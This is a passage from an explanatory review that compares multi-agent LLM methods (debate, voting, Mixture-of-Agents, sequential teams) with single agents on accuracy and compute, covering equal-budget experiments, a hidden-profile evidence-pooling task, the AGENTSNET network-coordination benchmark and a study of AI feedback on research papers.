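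The debate was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a vote over 16 samples, which used only 13,982 tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of the debate, so debate could still have a small benefit. Mixture-of-Agents did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below a vote of equal cost.

In another condition, the program replaced every peer message with text about a different question. Accuracy was 55.0%, 1.7 points lower than in the real debate, so the content of the messages made little difference. *The Cost of Consensus* used a similar control and found much the same result. Both studies used small models, which may be poor at using a peer's argument.

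### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested larger models that reason before they answer. They matched single-agent and multi-agent systems on thinking tokens, which include intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. They used questions from FRAMES and four-step questions from MuSiQue, both of which require connecting several facts.

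A single agent received the whole budget for one call. The teams divided the same budget among their members:

- In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, agents worked through them in order, and an aggregator wrote the answer.
- In the debate, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other, and an aggregator chose the final answer.
- In the ensemble, several agents answered separately and a judge picked the best answer.

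The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over both collections and four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
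| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no method produced useful reasoning. Debate's eight-point lead at that budget may come from the answers and criticism that the agents could still write outside it. At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average of these four methods, but its lead over debate was never more than 3.0 points and fell to 0.6 at the largest budget.

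The averages also don't show large differences between models. On MuSiQue with a budget of 1,000 tokens or more, DeepSeek was 6 to 9 points more accurate alone than in a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3 to 5 points more accurate in a debate. Part of Gemini's gain seems to come from thinking longer, because the gap narrowed when a prompt asked the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering.

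The budgets were upper limits, and models often used far fewer tokens. With a 1,000-token budget on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer than 300 visible thinking tokens on average as a single agent and roughly 500 in the sequential team. The single agent was still more accurate, at 33.1% compared with 28.7%, even though the team did more reasoning, as far as visible tokens measure it.

### The argument from information

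Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team passes on. The agents write M from C, so M can't hold any information about Y that C lacks:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

I measures how much information one variable contains about another, and the result is known as the data processing inequality. For example, a summary of a document can't contain more information about the document's subject than the document does. An ideal reasoner with access to C therefore makes no more errors than one with access only to M.

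The argument assumes that the single agent has all the evidence and uses it perfectly, and that the team bases its final decision on the messages alone. It also doesn't account for budgets, which the experiment is about. An agent's notes to itself don't add new evidence about the answer either, yet step-by-step reasoning clearly helps. Real models have limited computation, and the inequality doesn't show whether they use it better alone or in a team.

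To test the assumption that a model uses its context perfectly, Tran and Kiela damaged the context that Qwen3-30B-A3B received. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with a mask symbol or random words, the sequential team outperformed the single agent. When they replaced only 30%, the single agent stayed ahead. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, so a longer prompt alone did not give the team an advantage.

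### A result in favour of exchange

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, which does not reason at length before answering, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They varied the number of samples, agents, rounds and layers, and compared methods at similar estimated running times, up to about 20 times that of a single answer. The table shows the best result for each method:

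| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | One sample | 64.3 |
| Majority vote | Ten samples | 68.7 |
| Debate | Four agents, two answers each | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | Five models, four layers | 71.4 |

Self-refinement did worse than a single answer. Voting stopped improving at around ten samples, so a larger vote would probably not have caught up. Debate was most accurate with two answers per agent, and more rounds either had no clear effect or lowered accuracy.

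The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points over voting are small, since each accuracy figure is based on 1,000 questions and has a margin of error of about 3 points. The table also shows only each method's best configuration, chosen on the same questions used to score it. This favours debate and Mixture-of-Agents, which have two settings to vary, while voting has one. Still, Wunderlich and colleagues found similar patterns on a second benchmark, so chance is less likely to explain the whole result.

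Part of the disagreement with PACE comes from how each study measures computation. A model can process all of a prompt's tokens at once, but it must write an answer one token at a time. With the formulas and hardware figures that Wunderlich and colleagues used, the 70B model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one, so reading what peers wrote adds relatively little time. The debate that used as many tokens as 39 samples would take only about as long to run as 18.

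That ratio depends on the assumption that the hardware handles 16 requests at once. At about 200 requests, the same formulas would give equal times for reading and writing, and the total computing time would return to that of 39 samples. A designer therefore can't tell which method takes less computing time without knowing how the model will run.

The quality of the responses mattered too. The 70B model had an accuracy of 64.3% when it answered alone but 52.9% when it combined responses from five 8B models, so reading weak responses lowered its accuracy. With the roles reversed, an 8B model combining the 70B models' responses scored 69.6%.

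### When agents know different things

In most of these experiments, every agent received the same question and evidence, so their messages could add computation but no new evidence. The extra computation can still help. In the knights-and-knaves puzzles, for example, the prompt contains every clue, but a peer's proof can save an agent the work of finding one itself. Agents built on different models may have learned different facts in training, so their messages might add new information even when they share a prompt.

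Agents may need to exchange information when the evidence is divided among them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with three random bits and three agents that each see a different bit. The right answer is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0.

An agent that has only its own bit can only guess the answer. A second bit doesn't help, because the answer still depends entirely on the third. With all three bits, the agent can answer with certainty. If one message is missing, the others are therefore useless, and the agent can't recover the missing bit by reasoning alone.

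Divided evidence can also confuse a comparison, because a team with more tools or retrieved documents than its baseline may win thanks to the extra information, as Ao and colleagues argue. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) draw on this argument in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They tested five ways of coordinating Claude Opus 4.6 on forecasts of 100 real events, using the same information for each and turning web search off. No pair of methods differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. However, a sample of 100 events would miss all but large differences, and the methods used different amounts of computation.

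### A test with hidden clues

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then tested whether agents pool evidence when they need to, using a hidden-profile task, a type that psychologists developed to study human groups. Five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see four criteria that favour a wrong candidate. Six further criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of those. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 200 problems:

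| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
| Debate with messages from other problems | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Vote over five separate answers | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 separate answers | 1.0 | 23,002 |

Debate beat a vote that used nearly the same amount of compute by 17 points. The larger vote did worse than the smaller one because most agents chose the wrong candidate on the evidence they had, and more votes make the leading candidate more likely to win. But the debate still scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and agents scored higher when the real messages were replaced with messages from other problems. The debate's lead over voting therefore doesn't show that agents combined their clues.

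The transcripts suggest two reasons for the failure. First, in 94% of problems, at least one agent left out some of its private criteria. Second, the agents reinforced one another's mistakes. When an agent and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that choice 4.4% of the time in a real debate, compared with 63% when the messages it received came from other problems.

DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small reasoning model, failed in a different way in an exploratory test with 50 problems. It wrote 94% of its text as private reasoning that its peers never received. It solved every problem when one prompt contained all the evidence, but none when the evidence was divided among the agents.

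A designer who can put all the evidence in one prompt should therefore do that first. The single agent used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. When evidence is divided, exchange between agents can help only if the evidence can't be pooled, for instance because it is too long for one context window. Even then, each agent has to recognise which of its facts the others need.

### Agents that can reach only their neighbours

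*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tasks in which agents have to coordinate across a network. Each agent knows the names of its neighbours and can send messages only to them. All agents write at the same time and read the replies in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, each gives a final answer.

For tasks that involve the whole network, the number of rounds is 2D + 1, where D is the largest number of steps between any two agents. A circle of six agents would get seven rounds, although information can cross it in three.

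The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents:

| Task | What the agents have to do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All give the same value, 0 or 1 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Leader election | Exactly one says it is the leader | 89 | 96 | 86 |
| Matching | Pair up until no two neighbours are both unpaired | 75 | 55 | 12 |
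| Colouring | Choose a group that none of their neighbours is in | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Vertex cover | Pick coordinators so that every link has one, with none to spare | 73 | 40 | 22 |

Consensus may need little communication, because copies of one model could all default to the same value. The last three tasks are harder because each agent's choice has to fit those of its neighbours. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 80%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

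Grötschla and colleagues also found that the success rate of the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash fell to almost zero in networks of 100 agents. Strict scoring explains part of this drop, since a run fails if even one agent is wrong. If each of 100 agents independently acted correctly 99% of the time, all of them would be correct in only about 37% of runs.

The transcripts also point to failures of communication. Some teams agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, each agent followed a plan without telling its neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what neighbours told them, including false statements about the network. But some noticed when two neighbours' choices conflicted and helped to resolve the conflict.

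### Feedback on research papers

Exchange between agents might be especially useful for an open-ended task like criticizing a research paper, since different readers notice different problems. MARG, an early system, divided a paper's sections among agents to get around context window limits. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) reports that 29% of MARG's comments were generic, compared with 60% for a single GPT-4 agent. The improvement could have come from the agents' discussion or from each agent having less to read.

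Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, compared a single pass by a stronger, frontier model with two debate systems that they had built and expected to win. They registered their plan in advance. The researchers behind 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, each ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful each report was for improving it. The reports, one from the single pass and one from each debate system, had the same length and format, and the researchers did not know which was which.

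The authors preferred the single pass. On average, they ranked it 0.66 places higher than one debate system (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places higher than the other (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports, the average rank was about 1.6 for the single pass and about 2.2 for each debate system, where 1 is best.

The second debate system used roughly 30 times as many tokens as the single pass. The single pass still won, so the debate's extra tokens can't explain the result. The common report length may have held the debate systems back if it made them leave out useful comments. The study also measured how useful the reports seemed to researchers whose papers were already finished, and did not check whether the advice improved the papers.

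Gemini, an AI judge whose model family had written none of the reports, instead ranked the more expensive debate system first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's real referee report last, whereas authors who remembered that report usually ranked it first. Havranek and Irsova therefore warn against replacing authors with AI judges. Their warning is also relevant to Mixture-of-Agents and Attention-MoA, whose best-known gains on open-ended requests were measured by an AI evaluator's preferences.
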